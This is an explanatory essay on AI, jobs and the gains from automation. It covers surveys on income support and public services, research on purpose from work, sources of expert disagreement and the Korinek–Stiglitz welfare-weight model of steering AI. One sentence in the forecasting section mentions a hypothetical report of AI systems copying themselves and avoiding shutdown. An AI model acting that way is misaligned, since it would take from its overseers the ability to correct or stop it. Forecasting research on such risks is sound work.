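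The claim about laziness is also partly factual. Researchers can check whether people who receive a guaranteed income drink more or stop looking after their families. Evidence might therefore change the minds of people who prefer jobs because they fear idleness, but it would matter less to those who simply think work is part of a good life.

People who care about purpose and people who mainly fear idleness might both vote for guaranteed jobs but want different kinds. The first group will object to pointless tasks, while the second may accept anything that keeps others busy.

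### Public services without the government

Participants in the Collective Intelligence Project's research seemed to contradict themselves about how to share the gains from AI. When asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57 per cent chose free public services such as health care, education and housing, and 10 per cent chose cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67 per cent wanted cash sent straight to people, and 9 per cent wanted government grants or better public services.

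The organisation suspects that people want public services but do not trust public institutions to provide them. Its other results fit this explanation. About 56 per cent of participants distrusted their government to do what is right, while 27 per cent trusted it. Corruption was the most common concern about any AI wealth fund, named by nearly half of participants. For a worldwide fund, 69 per cent preferred a large representative council, but only 11 per cent wanted governments to appoint its members.

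The two questions also differ in who would provide the services. A town can run a clinic, but a global fund would struggle to run clinics in dozens of countries, so someone could consistently want services from the town and cash from the fund. The question about the fund did not offer work as an option, so the 67 per cent who chose cash were not choosing it over work.

### Does purpose have to come from paid work?

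Acemoglu, in *Redesigning AI*, the lead essay of a Boston Review forum, argued that most people need "meaningful employment" to have a "viable social purpose". He also called it a fantasy to build shared prosperity mainly on redistribution. If he is right, money alone cannot compensate displaced workers, and society has a strong reason to steer AI towards tools that keep people in work. He again made the case for such tools five years later, in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To* (2026).

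The economist Daniel Susskind replied in the same forum that people can find purpose outside paid work. About 15 million people in the United Kingdom volunteer, roughly half the number of paid employees. In the United States, 53 per cent of workers said they were not engaged in their work and another 13 per cent were actively disengaged. Susskind also thought Acemoglu had no plan for what to do if steering failed. He compared this to fighting climate change by cutting emissions without preparing for higher temperatures. He asked whether redistribution could not help if AI left 15 or 20 per cent of people without work.

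Susskind (2023), in *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, later distinguished the claim that work can give people meaning from the claim that they cannot find meaning without it. Acemoglu's case against relying on redistribution depends on the second claim. If raising children or running a football club can give people as much purpose as a job, losing the job need not leave them without purpose.

The best evidence for Acemoglu's view comes from studies of unemployment. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose flax mill had closed. By 1932, nobody was working in three quarters of its families. People dropped out of political parties, stopped attending cultural events and walked more slowly. Poverty must explain some of this, but later studies find that unemployment reduces life satisfaction by more than the loss of income can account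 for.

Susskind replies that all this evidence comes from societies that expect adults to work. Being unemployed may feel less shameful when most of the neighbours are too, and people might find other ways to fill their days. Attitudes to work have changed before. Aristotle thought the life of a tradesman was ignoble, and ancient Thebes barred people from office unless they had stayed out of trade for ten years. This shows that respect for work varies, but not that a whole society could live happily without work, because Thebes had other people to do it.

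Supporters of a "post-work" position go further than Susskind and want society to depend less on paid work. Spencer (2026), in *Envisioning the Future of Work*, contrasts this position with the hopes of economists such as Acemoglu. Post-work supporters would regard some of the jobs Acemoglu wants to save as a burden that AI could free people from.

Both surveys suggest that Susskind underestimates how much purpose people get from their jobs. Two thirds of participants in the Global Dialogue thought their job made a meaningful contribution, and 81 per cent of Jacobs's respondents were satisfied with their jobs. The American figures Susskind cites measure engagement rather than purpose, and a teacher who is fed up with her school can still believe that teaching matters.

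Yet the surveys give even less support to the claim that people cannot find purpose elsewhere. About three quarters of the workers Jacobs surveyed would leave their jobs in exchange for their current salary or less, and many of those with the strongest sense of purpose expected to volunteer or care for others. They may be wrong about how they would spend their time, since the unemployed people of Marienthal borrowed fewer library books even though they had plenty of time to read.

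### What money can replace

Jacobs uses a simple formula to show how much income would compensate someone for giving up work:

*Income needed = salary + (non-monetary value of working − non-monetary value of not working) ÷ value of an extra unit of money*

The disagreement over preserving work can be expressed in money by putting a value on the purpose, company and status that jobs provide. Suppose two colleagues each earn 40,000. The first gets purpose and friendship from her job that she could not fully replace outside it. She values the difference at 8,000, so she would need 48,000 to be as well off without the job. The second finds the work dull and would pay 8,000 to escape it, so he would need only 32,000. If AI replaces them both and the government pays each 40,000, she is 8,000 worse off and he is 8,000 better off.

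Cash equal to lost pay cannot fully compensate people who value their work for more than the money. A larger payment could, unless nothing outside work can replace what they lose. But the government cannot tell from people's incomes who needs more, because some people at every income level value work for its own sake.

Jacobs concludes that income support may be necessary but will probably not be enough. But by the formula, this applies most clearly to the quarter of workers who would not leave for their full salary. The other three quarters implied that, apart from the pay, they would be at least as happy without their current job. That could change if AI eliminated most other jobs too, because many of those willing to quit planned to work elsewhere.

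Money may also do less to calm political anger among people who value their work for more than the pay. Jacobs found that workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry had a more negative view of AI's effect on politics. The link was stronger among the three non-transactional types of worker, though transactional workers were the most negative overall. The survey cannot show that fear of AI caused these views.

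### Different measures of success

The two best-known policies for a world with too little work are a universal basic income, which guarantees everyone an income, and a job guarantee, under which the state employs people who cannot find work. Both provide an income, but only the job guarantee tries to replace the lost job. Susskind said in *Work in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a Brookings panel discussion with Acemoglu, that supporters of the two policies disagree less about economics than about work and meaning.

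Their supporters would also read the same statistics differently. Suppose a country introduces a basic income and the share of adults in work falls from 75 to 50 per cent, while poverty stays low. Someone who wants to free people from work could call this a triumph, while someone who thinks people need jobs would see a disaster that doesn't show up in the income figures. An official who has promised to adjust policy as AI's effects unfold would not know whether to treat the fall in employment as a problem or a success. In economic models, too, counting the non-monetary value of work can change which policy ranks best.

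Many liberal philosophers think the state should be neutral between different ideas of a good life. John Rawls, for example, believed people want meaningful work but did not include it among the basic goods that a just society should distribute. Susskind points out that this neutrality assumes there are enough jobs for people to choose how they want to live. If AI leaves too few, a government that creates jobs favours people who want to work, and one that only sends money favours people who are content without work.

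A country could offer both a basic income and a public job to anyone who wanted one. This would be expensive, and people would still argue about how generous each should be, but individuals would have more say in whether they work. They have no such say in the kinds of AI that companies build. If a hospital installs software that replaces all its receptionists, those who loved the job lose it along with those who wanted to leave.

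## Is the disagreement about values, facts or interests?

Experts who argue about AI and jobs disagree mostly about what will happen and why, and much less about what would be good. The public's demands depend on who gains and who loses, but people on the left and right want different rules even when they consider the same outcome. Values matter most when people have to choose between things they all want, because they cannot settle that choice with evidence.

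### What experts disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, traced disagreements about AI to the claims they rest on. They used almost all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show whose guests include AI researchers and technology entrepreneurs. Two language models separately extracted each guest's conclusions about AI's risks and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. A third model compared the two versions and produced a final one.

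The models labelled each premise as a claim about present or past facts, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. They then paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one and looked for premises that contradicted each other. Some contradictions would disappear if the speakers settled a deeper one. Koçak and colleagues call the deeper ones root disagreements, and sorted them by type for three debates:

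| Percentage of root disagreements | Forecasts | Causes | Present or past facts | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 48 | 38 | 8 | 7 |
| Existential risk | 26 | 40 | 19 | 11 |
| Human relationships | 11 | 42 | 7 | 33 |

Definitions make up most of the remainder. The 33 per cent for relationships covers all value disagreements, including those that depend on deeper ones. Existential risk here means the risk that AI wipes out humanity or causes it comparable harm.

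About 86 per cent of the root disagreements in the jobs debate are about forecasts or causes. Optimists usually argue that new jobs have made up for lost ones in the past. Many pessimists reply that history is a poor guide because earlier machines took over routine tasks, but AI can also do the thinking. More data on employment should gradually favour one side or the other.

Data would help less in the debate about relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, who develops AI companions, argued that they reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute her measurements, but he thought contact with real people was better, regardless of how lonely people felt. This was the smallest of the three debates, so its high share of value disagreements could be due to chance.

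Optimists and pessimists often don't contradict each other. For example, someone can believe both that AI will create new kinds of work and that many people will suffer before they find it. Only 37 per cent of the pairs about jobs had incompatible conclusions.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect automation to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared and whether displaced workers will recover without government help, and evidence could settle both questions. But they also disagree about whether the change is worth the damage to social stability, and whether a change that is good on average still calls for urgent action to help those who lose out, so they might want different policies even if they agreed on every forecast.

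The 7 per cent figure for values may understate how much values matter for policy. It measures how often value disagreements occur, but a single one can be enough to prevent two people from agreeing. People interviewed about the future also tend to make forecasts, whereas a parliament deciding whether to save a particular kind of job has to judge what that job is worth. And guests on one podcast may share more values than the citizens of one country do, let alone people in different countries.

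Another objection is that people often leave their values unstated. The models had to infer 43 per cent of the value judgements in the guests' arguments. They seem to be good at this, since two doctoral students checked 200 arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. But the models cannot detect whether a guest believes a forecast because it suits him. Some of the guests run AI companies, and they are unlikely to mention their financial stake when they defend a prediction. Some disagreements over forecasts may therefore reflect conflicts of interest.

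### Whether discussion closes the gap

People who disagree about facts might be expected to converge when they share evidence and discuss it carefully. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this with 11 people worried about existential risk from AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, online and in video calls.

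The worried and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* barely converged. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Many participants who changed their forecasts did not credit the other side's arguments.

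Misunderstanding does not explain this, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups saw about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at almost all economically useful thinking by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was a report by independent testers that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning whether this happened would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups, on average. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the extinction of many large animals after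 humans arrived.

Koçak and colleagues cite this project as independent evidence that experts' disagreements about AI are not moral ones. It is weak evidence for that, because participants were estimating the probability of a catastrophe, which does not depend on how bad the catastrophe would be. The project was therefore unlikely to uncover a disagreement about values. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open whether motives, and not only evidence, influenced the forecasts. The project does show that a disagreement about facts can survive weeks of careful discussion.

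*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

People can sometimes agree on what to do without first agreeing on the facts. Acemoglu and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson have publicly disagreed about how much AI will raise productivity; Brynjolfsson expects much larger gains. Yet both want companies to develop AI that complements workers, Acemoglu said in an interview (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*).

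### Who gains and who loses

Most people want some regulation of AI, so public disagreement is largely about how strict it should be. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) found strong support for regulation in seven countries. Sacchi and Buzzelli (Social Europe, 2026) report a survey, begun in 2024, of 24,493 people in nine European countries, South Korea and the United States. Majorities in all 11 countries wanted an independent authority to oversee generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

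Survey respondents also said how strictly governments should regulate AI in three scenarios where it displaces workers. Support for strict rules was highest when companies cut jobs without making more profit, lower when the cuts raised profits, and lowest when new jobs also appeared.

This pattern held across the political spectrum, and radical-right voters responded to the employment effects as much as anyone else. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the scenario mattered at least as much as ideology. When new jobs appeared, even people on the left came close to wanting less than moderate regulation.

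People with different politics agree, to some extent, about what would make strict rules less necessary. Suppose, for illustration, that voters rate how strict they want the rules to be from 0 to 10. A left-wing voter chooses 8 if she expects AI only to destroy jobs and 6 if she expects it to create them too, while a right-wing voter chooses 6 and 4 in the same two cases. If she expects only losses and he expects new jobs, she will choose 8 and he will choose 4. If they agreed on a forecast, the gap between them would shrink from four points to two.

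Those last two points need not come from values. The right-wing voter may doubt that officials can write sensible rules, or may expect the new jobs to pay better than the old ones. The survey's scenarios left both questions open. The remaining ideological gap is therefore the most that values could explain, assuming respondents took the scenarios at face value.

People wanted the strictest rules when job cuts benefited nobody. If they mainly resented companies for getting rich at workers' expense, they should have been strictest when the cuts raised profits, so the responses do not look like a simple conflict between workers and shareholders, either. They may see job losses that benefit nobody as pure waste, or expect some of the profits from other cuts to reach other people through taxes and investment.

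Most workers in YouGov's survey were not worried about their own jobs, so people are not just protecting themselves. Heinrich and Witko argue in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* that people's views of regulation probably reflect both their own interests and their concern for society.

Interests may explain more of the disagreement between countries. Support for strict workplace rules was among the strongest in Britain and the United States, and lower in Denmark and Norway. Social Europe suggests that people accept looser rules where unemployment insurance is more generous. A Dane and an American with the same values could want different rules because the Dane has less to lose if she loses her job to software. With only 11 countries, though, other explanations are hard to rule out.

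### Why good things conflict

Even if everyone agreed on the facts and had nothing personal at stake, they might still disagree. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave one reason in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), where he argued that the things people rightly value can conflict. Liberty and equality are both good, but a society may have to give up some of one to get more of the other, and no common scale shows how much to give up.

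Berlin thought that liberty and equality really are valuable, and that we can understand people who rank them differently. He did not mean that any choice is as good as any other, or that values are just a matter of taste. Patients at a hospital that could replace its receptionists with software might want both lower costs and a human at the front desk. If the hospital can't provide both, they will lose something valuable whichever it chooses, and more data about the software will not prevent that.

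People compare very different goods all the time, but one person's choice doesn't settle how a government should value those goods for everyone else. A nurse who agrees to work nights for extra pay, for example, reveals only what her own evenings are worth to her.

Berlin's argument explains why these choices are hard, but it explains less well why people make them differently, since even a single patient who wants both lower costs and a human receptionist faces the same conflict. John Rawls addressed disagreement between people more directly in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He listed "burdens of judgement", reasons why sensible people who argue in good faith still reach different conclusions.

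People disagree partly because the evidence is often complicated and contradictory. They may also agree about which considerations matter but give them different weights. Concepts such as fairness are vague, so people have to use their judgement in difficult cases. People's experiences also influence how they weigh both evidence and values. Someone who has spent a year out of work may see the risks of automation differently from someone who has struggled to keep a small business open.

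Rawls knew that prejudice and self-interest also cause disagreement, but he thought much of it would remain without them. He thought we should not expect free people to agree on such questions, even if right answers exist. He therefore looked for an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same rules for different moral reasons.

The burdens of judgement can also affect disagreements about facts, and they fit the forecasting project well. Both groups had access to the same arguments, but the worried participants trusted long theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did. Arntz and co-authors found something similar when they told members of the public about research in which automation had no net effect on employment. The information made people less worried on average, but its effect on the policies they wanted depended on their existing beliefs, and it sometimes moved people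 in opposite directions.

Rawls's explanation can excuse too much. A company that disputes strong evidence against its product can claim that reasonable people disagree. Before accepting that claim, we would want to know whether the company would read the evidence the same way if a competitor made the product.

### Shared values and a disputed interview list

John P. Nelson thinks people have more in common than such arguments suggest. In *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), he argues that societies already share many basic beliefs about people's rights, their obligations to one another and how governments should act. The policy scholar Barry Bozeman calls these beliefs public values. On this view, people mostly disagree about how to achieve these values and what they mean in a particular case.

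Bozeman surveyed more than 2,000 US citizens and found that over 90 per cent supported principles such as freedom of speech, gender equality and physical safety. More than 80 per cent supported privacy, economic opportunity and access to health care. Nelson wants governments to use public values as a checklist for AI policy, and to give citizens time to work out together what the values require.

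These figures are consistent with Berlin's argument. People can support every item on a list without ranking them, but his argument was about what happens when they have to choose. Gallup's separate questions about people's feelings towards AI didn't make them choose either. Bozeman's survey also covers only one country, and Lichtenberg quotes Acemoglu as seeing a "significant divergence in values" between more and less educated people even within that country.

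Nelson says everyone supports fairness in the abstract but people disagree vehemently about what is fair in hiring. Suppose a hospital uses AI to choose 30 people to interview for nursing jobs. The hospital has 100 applicants from a rich district, of whom 60 are qualified, and 100 from a poor district, of whom 30 are qualified. The AI identifies the qualified applicants perfectly and then picks 30 of them at random.

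One manager wants every qualified applicant to have the same chance of an interview. The hospital would then interview 20 people from the rich district and 10 from the poor one, which gives each qualified applicant a one-in-three chance. Another manager wants 15 interviews for each district, because people in the poor district had less opportunity to qualify. A qualified applicant from the poor district would then have a 50 per cent chance of an interview, compared with 25 per cent for one from the rich district.

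Both managers believe in fairness, and they agree about who is qualified. Better software would not settle their disagreement, because the software already makes no mistakes. The disagreement remains when they agree on the facts, so it is a value disagreement, although Nelson could describe it as one about how to apply a shared value. A lawmaker who wrote "hiring software must be fair" would not have resolved it.

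The shared value still leads the two managers to agree on some things. Neither would reject an applicant because of the applicant's religion, which rules out many ways of choosing. They might also agree to pay for nursing courses in the poor district, so that more people from there qualify next year. Part of their disagreement could turn out to be factual. If they learned that the qualification did not predict how well people do the job, both might stop requiring it, and the districts might then do equally well without any special rule.

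### How to tell them apart

A dispute about taxing automation shows how one might separate values, facts and interests. Two Democratic members of the US Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Greg Casar, have proposed taxing the use of AI to pay for jobs programmes, according to Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*. In the United Kingdom, between 55 and 58 per cent of Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green voters support an AI tax, compared with 38 per cent of Conservative voters, according to YouGov figures in CHC's *An AI tax in the UK*. One cannot tell from these figures alone why the voters disagree.

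A pollster could find the factual part of the disagreement by giving everyone the same forecast and asking again. For example, she could tell them to assume the tax would save 1,000 jobs and reduce the country's output by £50 million a year. If Labour and Conservative voters then gave similar answers, they had mainly been disagreeing about what the tax would do.

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an invented political speech optimistic about AI and automation, and others read a pessimistic one. Among those who read no speech, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic speech raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic speech also led to more support for a robot tax than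 the optimistic one did.

Expectations therefore affect what people want, though a short speech changed the preferences of only a minority. The speeches did not isolate the effect of expectations, because they also contained promises, such as those in the pessimistic speech to protect workers and make the transition fair. A cleaner test would change the forecast and leave out the promises.

People also disagree about which forecast is right. In 2018, South Korea cut its tax credit for large companies that invest in automation from 7 to 3 per cent, which made robots more expensive to buy. The affected industries then installed fewer robots, according to ITIF, a think tank that opposes robot taxes (ITIF 2026). Supporters of a tax may see this as evidence that it protects workers, but ITIF thinks robots can increase manufacturing employment, in which case fewer robots could mean fewer jobs.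 Both views are consistent with the drop in installations, so employment records from those industries would help to settle the question.

The next step is to ask people about a similar policy in which they have no personal stake. The pollster could ask a robot manufacturer about a tax on software in an industry where he owns nothing. If he supports that tax but opposes a similar one on robots, his objection is probably about his own income. Offering people compensation is a less reliable test, because a warehouse worker who turns down a payment for losing her job may be holding out for more, or she may value the work itself.

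Neither test is perfect. People may misreport what they would want in an imaginary situation, and someone told to assume that a tax saves jobs may still believe that it doesn't. But any disagreement that remains after both tests is more likely to be about values. The pollster can then ask how much output people would give up to keep one person in work.

Suppose the warehouse worker would give up 80,000 pounds a year for each job and the manufacturer would give up 20,000. In the pollster's example, each job costs 50,000, so the worker supports the tax and the manufacturer opposes it. If each job cost 10,000, both would support it, and if each cost 100,000, both would oppose it. In either case they would agree about the tax, even though their values would differ as much as before.

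## Does the best direction for AI depend on whose welfare counts?

In July 2026, economists who disagree about much else signed the four-sentence statement "We Must Act Now". They warned that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They expected risks such as large-scale job losses, and opportunities such as much higher living standards. They asked economists, policymakers and technology leaders to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

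One kind of AI might make a country richer but its workers poorer, while another might raise wages but add less to the country's total income. Which is better depends on how much workers' gains count relative to everyone else's, unless the country can cheaply compensate the workers and actually does so.

### A statement without a policy

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the statement. The first signatories included 16 Nobel laureates, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, and within days nearly 2,000 people had signed. Axios lists Paul Krugman among the signatories from the political left, and Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen among those from the right. Fortune (2026) reported that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. Korinek is on leave from his university to work at Anthropic.

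The organisers won such broad support partly by naming no policy. The economics commentator Noah Smith wrote on his blog, Noahpinion, that he refused to sign for this reason. He thought the organisers might publish specific proposals later, and that people would associate him with those proposals even if he never endorsed them. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, a long-standing co-author of Brynjolfsson's, writing as geekway, chose to edit the letter instead of signing it.

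Acemoglu did sign, but says in a post quoted by Smith that he felt unable to sign the first version and helped revise it. He wholeheartedly agreed with the closing words about steering, a position he says he has argued for more than a decade. Smith suspects that Acemoglu supplied those words, though Acemoglu has not said which part he changed.

Two of the people behind the statement, Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate whom The Decoder lists among the signatories, have spent years developing a model that sets out in some detail what steering would involve. But the economist John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution complained that the signatories wanted policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing".

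### How the model works

In a 2021 draft of their paper, Korinek and Stiglitz imagine a planner who chooses which technologies an economy uses. People earn money from what they own, such as their labour or their machines, and the choice of technology affects how much each of these earns. The planner judges the result by adding up everyone's welfare, after multiplying each person's by a weight:

*Social welfare = sum over all people of (weight × welfare from consumption)*

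Korinek and Stiglitz take the weights as given. A planner can use their mathematics to work out what to do once she has decided how much each person counts, but not to make that decision.

If a planner can move money between people at no cost, she should choose whichever technology produces the most and then share out the proceeds. The weights she gives to different people's welfare affect only how she shares them. If she cannot move money at all, people can spend only what they earn, and her choice of technology is her only way of helping anyone. She should then give up some output whenever the weighted gains to the people who benefit exceed the weighted losses to everyone else.

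Korinek and Stiglitz apply this to automation. Production consists of many tasks, each done by either machines or people. Suppose output is highest when machines do 40 per cent of the tasks. A competitive market would automate exactly that share, and the machines' owners would receive 40 per cent of all income and workers 60 per cent.

By their formula, stopping at 30 per cent would reduce output by only about 2 per cent, while raising workers' income by about 14 per cent and lowering owners' income by about 27 per cent. A planner who cares enough about workers would accept that trade-off. Stopping at 10 per cent, however, would reduce output by about a fifth.

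### Two kinds of AI and two groups of people

A simpler example makes the role of the weights easier to see. Suppose a country has equal numbers of owners and workers and can develop one of two kinds of AI. Labour-replacing AI gives owners 12 and costs workers 2. Labour-complementing AI gives owners 2 and workers 5. If *w* is the weight on workers and 1 − *w* is the weight on owners, the planner compares:

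*Labour-replacing AI: 12(1 − w) − 2w = 12 − 14w*

*Labour-complementing AI: 2(1 − w) + 5w = 2 + 3w*

The two are equal when *w* is 10/17, or about 0.59. Above that, labour-complementing AI is better.

| | Owners | Workers | Total | Weighted result if *w* = 0.5 | Weighted result if *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-replacing AI | +12 | −2 | +10 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Labour-complementing AI | +2 | +5 | +7 | 3.5 | 3.8 |

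A weight of 0.59 means that a gain to a worker counts about 1.43 times as much as the same gain to an owner. A planner could give workers this weight without caring more about them than about owners, because an extra £1,000 usually does more for someone with less money. Economists often assume that the value of an extra pound is inversely proportional to income. On that assumption, a planner who cares equally about everyone would choose labour-complementing AI if owners were more than about 43 per cent richer than workers, as long as the gains were small relative to both groups' incomes.

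The example so far counts only money, but some workers would not give up their jobs even if they were still paid their full salary. If labour-replacing AI also caused workers to lose purpose, companionship and status worth more than 3 to them, its total benefit would fall below 7, and labour-complementing AI would be better even with equal weights. Korinek and Stiglitz expect firms to neglect such losses because the market does not price them properly.

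### What compensation can change

Now suppose the government can tax owners and pay workers without losing any of the money. If it introduces labour-replacing AI and moves 8 from owners to workers, owners end up with 4 and workers with 6. Both groups are better off than with labour-complementing AI, and the same is true of any payment between 7 and 10. Nobody needs to agree on the weights, since both groups should prefer this arrangement.

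In practice, some of the money is lost because governments have to spend some of it on collecting the tax, some people avoid the tax, and others may invest less because of it. If 30 per cent of each payment is lost, a payment of 10 from owners delivers 7, and both groups end up exactly as well off as they would have been with labour-complementing AI. If more is lost, labour-replacing AI can no longer leave both groups better off than labour-complementing AI would.

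In this example, the weights matter for the choice of technology only if more than 30 per cent is lost or the government won't make the payments. If less is lost, a planner who is free to make transfers should choose labour-replacing AI whatever weight she gives to workers. A higher weight would only lead her to transfer more money. Two people who seem to disagree about how much workers matter might therefore actually disagree about how efficient the tax system is.

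Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, reach a similar conclusion in general terms. Everyone can support technological progress if the people who lose from it are compensated and compensating them is costless. If compensation costs too much, those people have good reason to oppose progress, and it would be a mistake to attribute their opposition to ignorance.

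Workers also have to believe that they will receive the transfer. Owners who have already gained 12 may not vote to hand over 8, and Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that large transfers would keep political support if much of the workforce depended on them. Workers who share this doubt should compare the two kinds of AI as if there were no transfer.

People may also disagree about what full compensation means. Paying workers 2 would restore what they had before the AI arrived, which is possible even if more than 80 per cent of each payment is lost. Paying them 7 would leave them as well off as the other kind of AI would have. An owner could reasonably object to compensating workers for an invention that nobody made, but a worker could reply that it wasn't made because the choice was left to the owners.

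The 2017 paper includes an argument for compensating workers that does not rely on sympathy for them. If people could have bought insurance before they knew whether they would be workers or innovators, they would have insured themselves against technology that lowers wages. The winners from AI would then owe the losers money under a contract. Nobody sold such insurance, partly because it is hard to write a contract about something that has not been invented. On this view, taxing the winners supplies the insurance that a perfect market would have offered. Someone who thinks people are entitled to whatever they earn in the actual market will probably not be persuaded, because nobody agreed to such a contract.

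Workers could also share in the gains by owning part of the companies. In the example, workers would prefer labour-replacing AI if they received more than 70 per cent of what now goes to owners, but they currently receive far less. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite an estimate that inequality in the ownership of US public shares exceeds 0.9, on a scale from 0 (everyone owns the same amount) to 1 (one person owns everything).

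### When owners and workers live in different countries

Suppose all the owners live in country A and all the workers live in country B. If each government counts only its own citizens' welfare, A prefers labour-replacing AI, which gives it 12 instead of 2, and B prefers labour-complementing AI, which gives it 5 instead of −2. The two governments might share the moral view that a government should look after its own people. Their dispute would then be a conflict of interest. It would become a dispute about values only if someone argued that A should care about B's workers too.

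Within one country, a parliament could tax owners to compensate workers, but no parliament has that power over both A and B. If A paid B 8, both countries would still be better off than with labour-complementing AI, but A has no reason to pay unless B can offer or withhold something A wants. B would not pay A to switch either, because A would lose 10 and B would gain only 7. If A's companies develop the technology and B has no influence over them, labour-replacing AI is the likely result.

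B could tax AI services sold within its borders, although that gets harder the more its economy depends on them. Growiec and colleagues consider a country where foreigners own part of the AI, so some of the income it generates goes abroad. They note that inequality within that country is the same whether this income goes to foreign owners or to AI systems that no human controls.

This pattern is plausible, although real countries are less neatly divided, since rich countries have plenty of workers and poor countries have some owners. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) warn in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that AI could reverse the gains that developing countries have made from joining the world economy. AI tends to save labour, which many of these countries have in abundance, and to favour a few dominant firms in developed countries. Signatories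 in California and Nairobi who both want AI that "benefits society" could therefore have different societies in mind.

### Can anyone predict which inventions help workers?

The planner in the example knows in advance what each kind of AI will do to each group. In Noahpinion, Smith objects that nobody has this knowledge. He points out that in 1765 James Watt could not have foreseen most uses of steam power, so could not have known whether the steam engine would create more jobs than it destroyed. Experts have also been wrong about specific occupations. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, predicted the end of human radiologists within a few years, but hiring and salaries in radiology boomed.

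The Economic Innovation Group had already raised this problem in connection with "so-so" technologies, which replace workers without raising productivity enough to create jobs elsewhere. Its example is the self-checkout kiosk, which leaves customers to do the cashier's work but saves the shop little money. To spot such a technology early, a regulator would have to predict how workers will use it, how much it will raise productivity, and whether it will create jobs at the firm's suppliers and customers. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) adds that the effects on jobs come from millions of decisions by businesses and entrepreneurs, which no policy plan can arrange.

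Korinek and Stiglitz themselves give some support to this objection. AI assistants that help people do their jobs are the usual example of labour-complementing AI. But if an assistant lets each worker do more, and customers don't want much more of the product, employers need fewer workers and wages can fall. Korinek and Stiglitz think this happened when ride-hailing apps cut the time drivers spent looking for passengers. An engineer who builds an assistant may know very well how it helps the user but have little idea how much more of the worker's product people will buy.

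Acemoglu's best reply is that one can know the overall mix of inventions is wrong without knowing what each invention will do. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that several forces lead companies to invest too little in AI that helps workers. The incentives of AI developers and the firms that buy from them may not match the interests of society. Technologies also develop along established paths, because it is easier to improve an existing kind of tool than to start on another. Finally, they think an ideology in favour of automation pervades the industry. If they are right, a general push towards AI that helps workers would do good on average, even if some of the favoured inventions turned out badly.

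Smith would answer that intentions are a poor guide to effects. Many people in the AI industry have expected their inventions to destroy jobs, but when he wrote, employment among people aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 was about the same as before ChatGPT. He concludes that existing AI may already complement workers quite well. Acemoglu infers job losses from the ambitions of AI companies, and Smith's point is a good argument against doing so. It also means that developers who try to help workers might end up replacing them. However, the statement is about AI radically more powerful than today's, and Smith accepts that AI might eventually destroy many jobs.

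How good the predictions need to be also depends on the weights. Suppose that an attempt to steer either produces the labour-complementing AI in the example or fails, leaving both groups with no gain or loss. If the country doesn't try to steer, it gets labour-replacing AI and pays no compensation. Someone who gives workers a weight of 0.6 should then try to steer only if the chance of success is above 95 per cent, while a chance of 18 per cent is enough for someone who gives them 0.8.

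Smith and Acemoglu could therefore agree on how often steering fails and still disagree about whether to try it. A failed attempt might also be worse than no attempt. Smith mentions the collectivisation of agriculture as a heavy-handed attempt to direct a whole sector that ended in disaster. If steering AI carried even a small risk of a similar disaster, everyone would need a higher chance of success to justify trying it.

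### Steering without picking inventions

Some ways of steering require much less foresight. Korinek and Stiglitz observe that labour is the most heavily taxed part of the economy, which encourages firms to replace it. Lower taxes on labour would make it cheaper to employ people alongside any kind of AI. The government would not have to identify which tools are good for workers, because each company could find out for itself what works. Watt did not know the future of steam and Hinton was wrong about radiologists, but neither example counts against this policy, because it does not depend on such predictions.

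Tax reform is one of nine policy directions that Acemoglu and colleagues proposed in February 2026. They also want targeted investment in health care and education, stronger enforcement of competition law, and intellectual property protection for workers' expertise. Such protection might, for example, let experienced mechanics demand payment when a company trains an AI system on their work.

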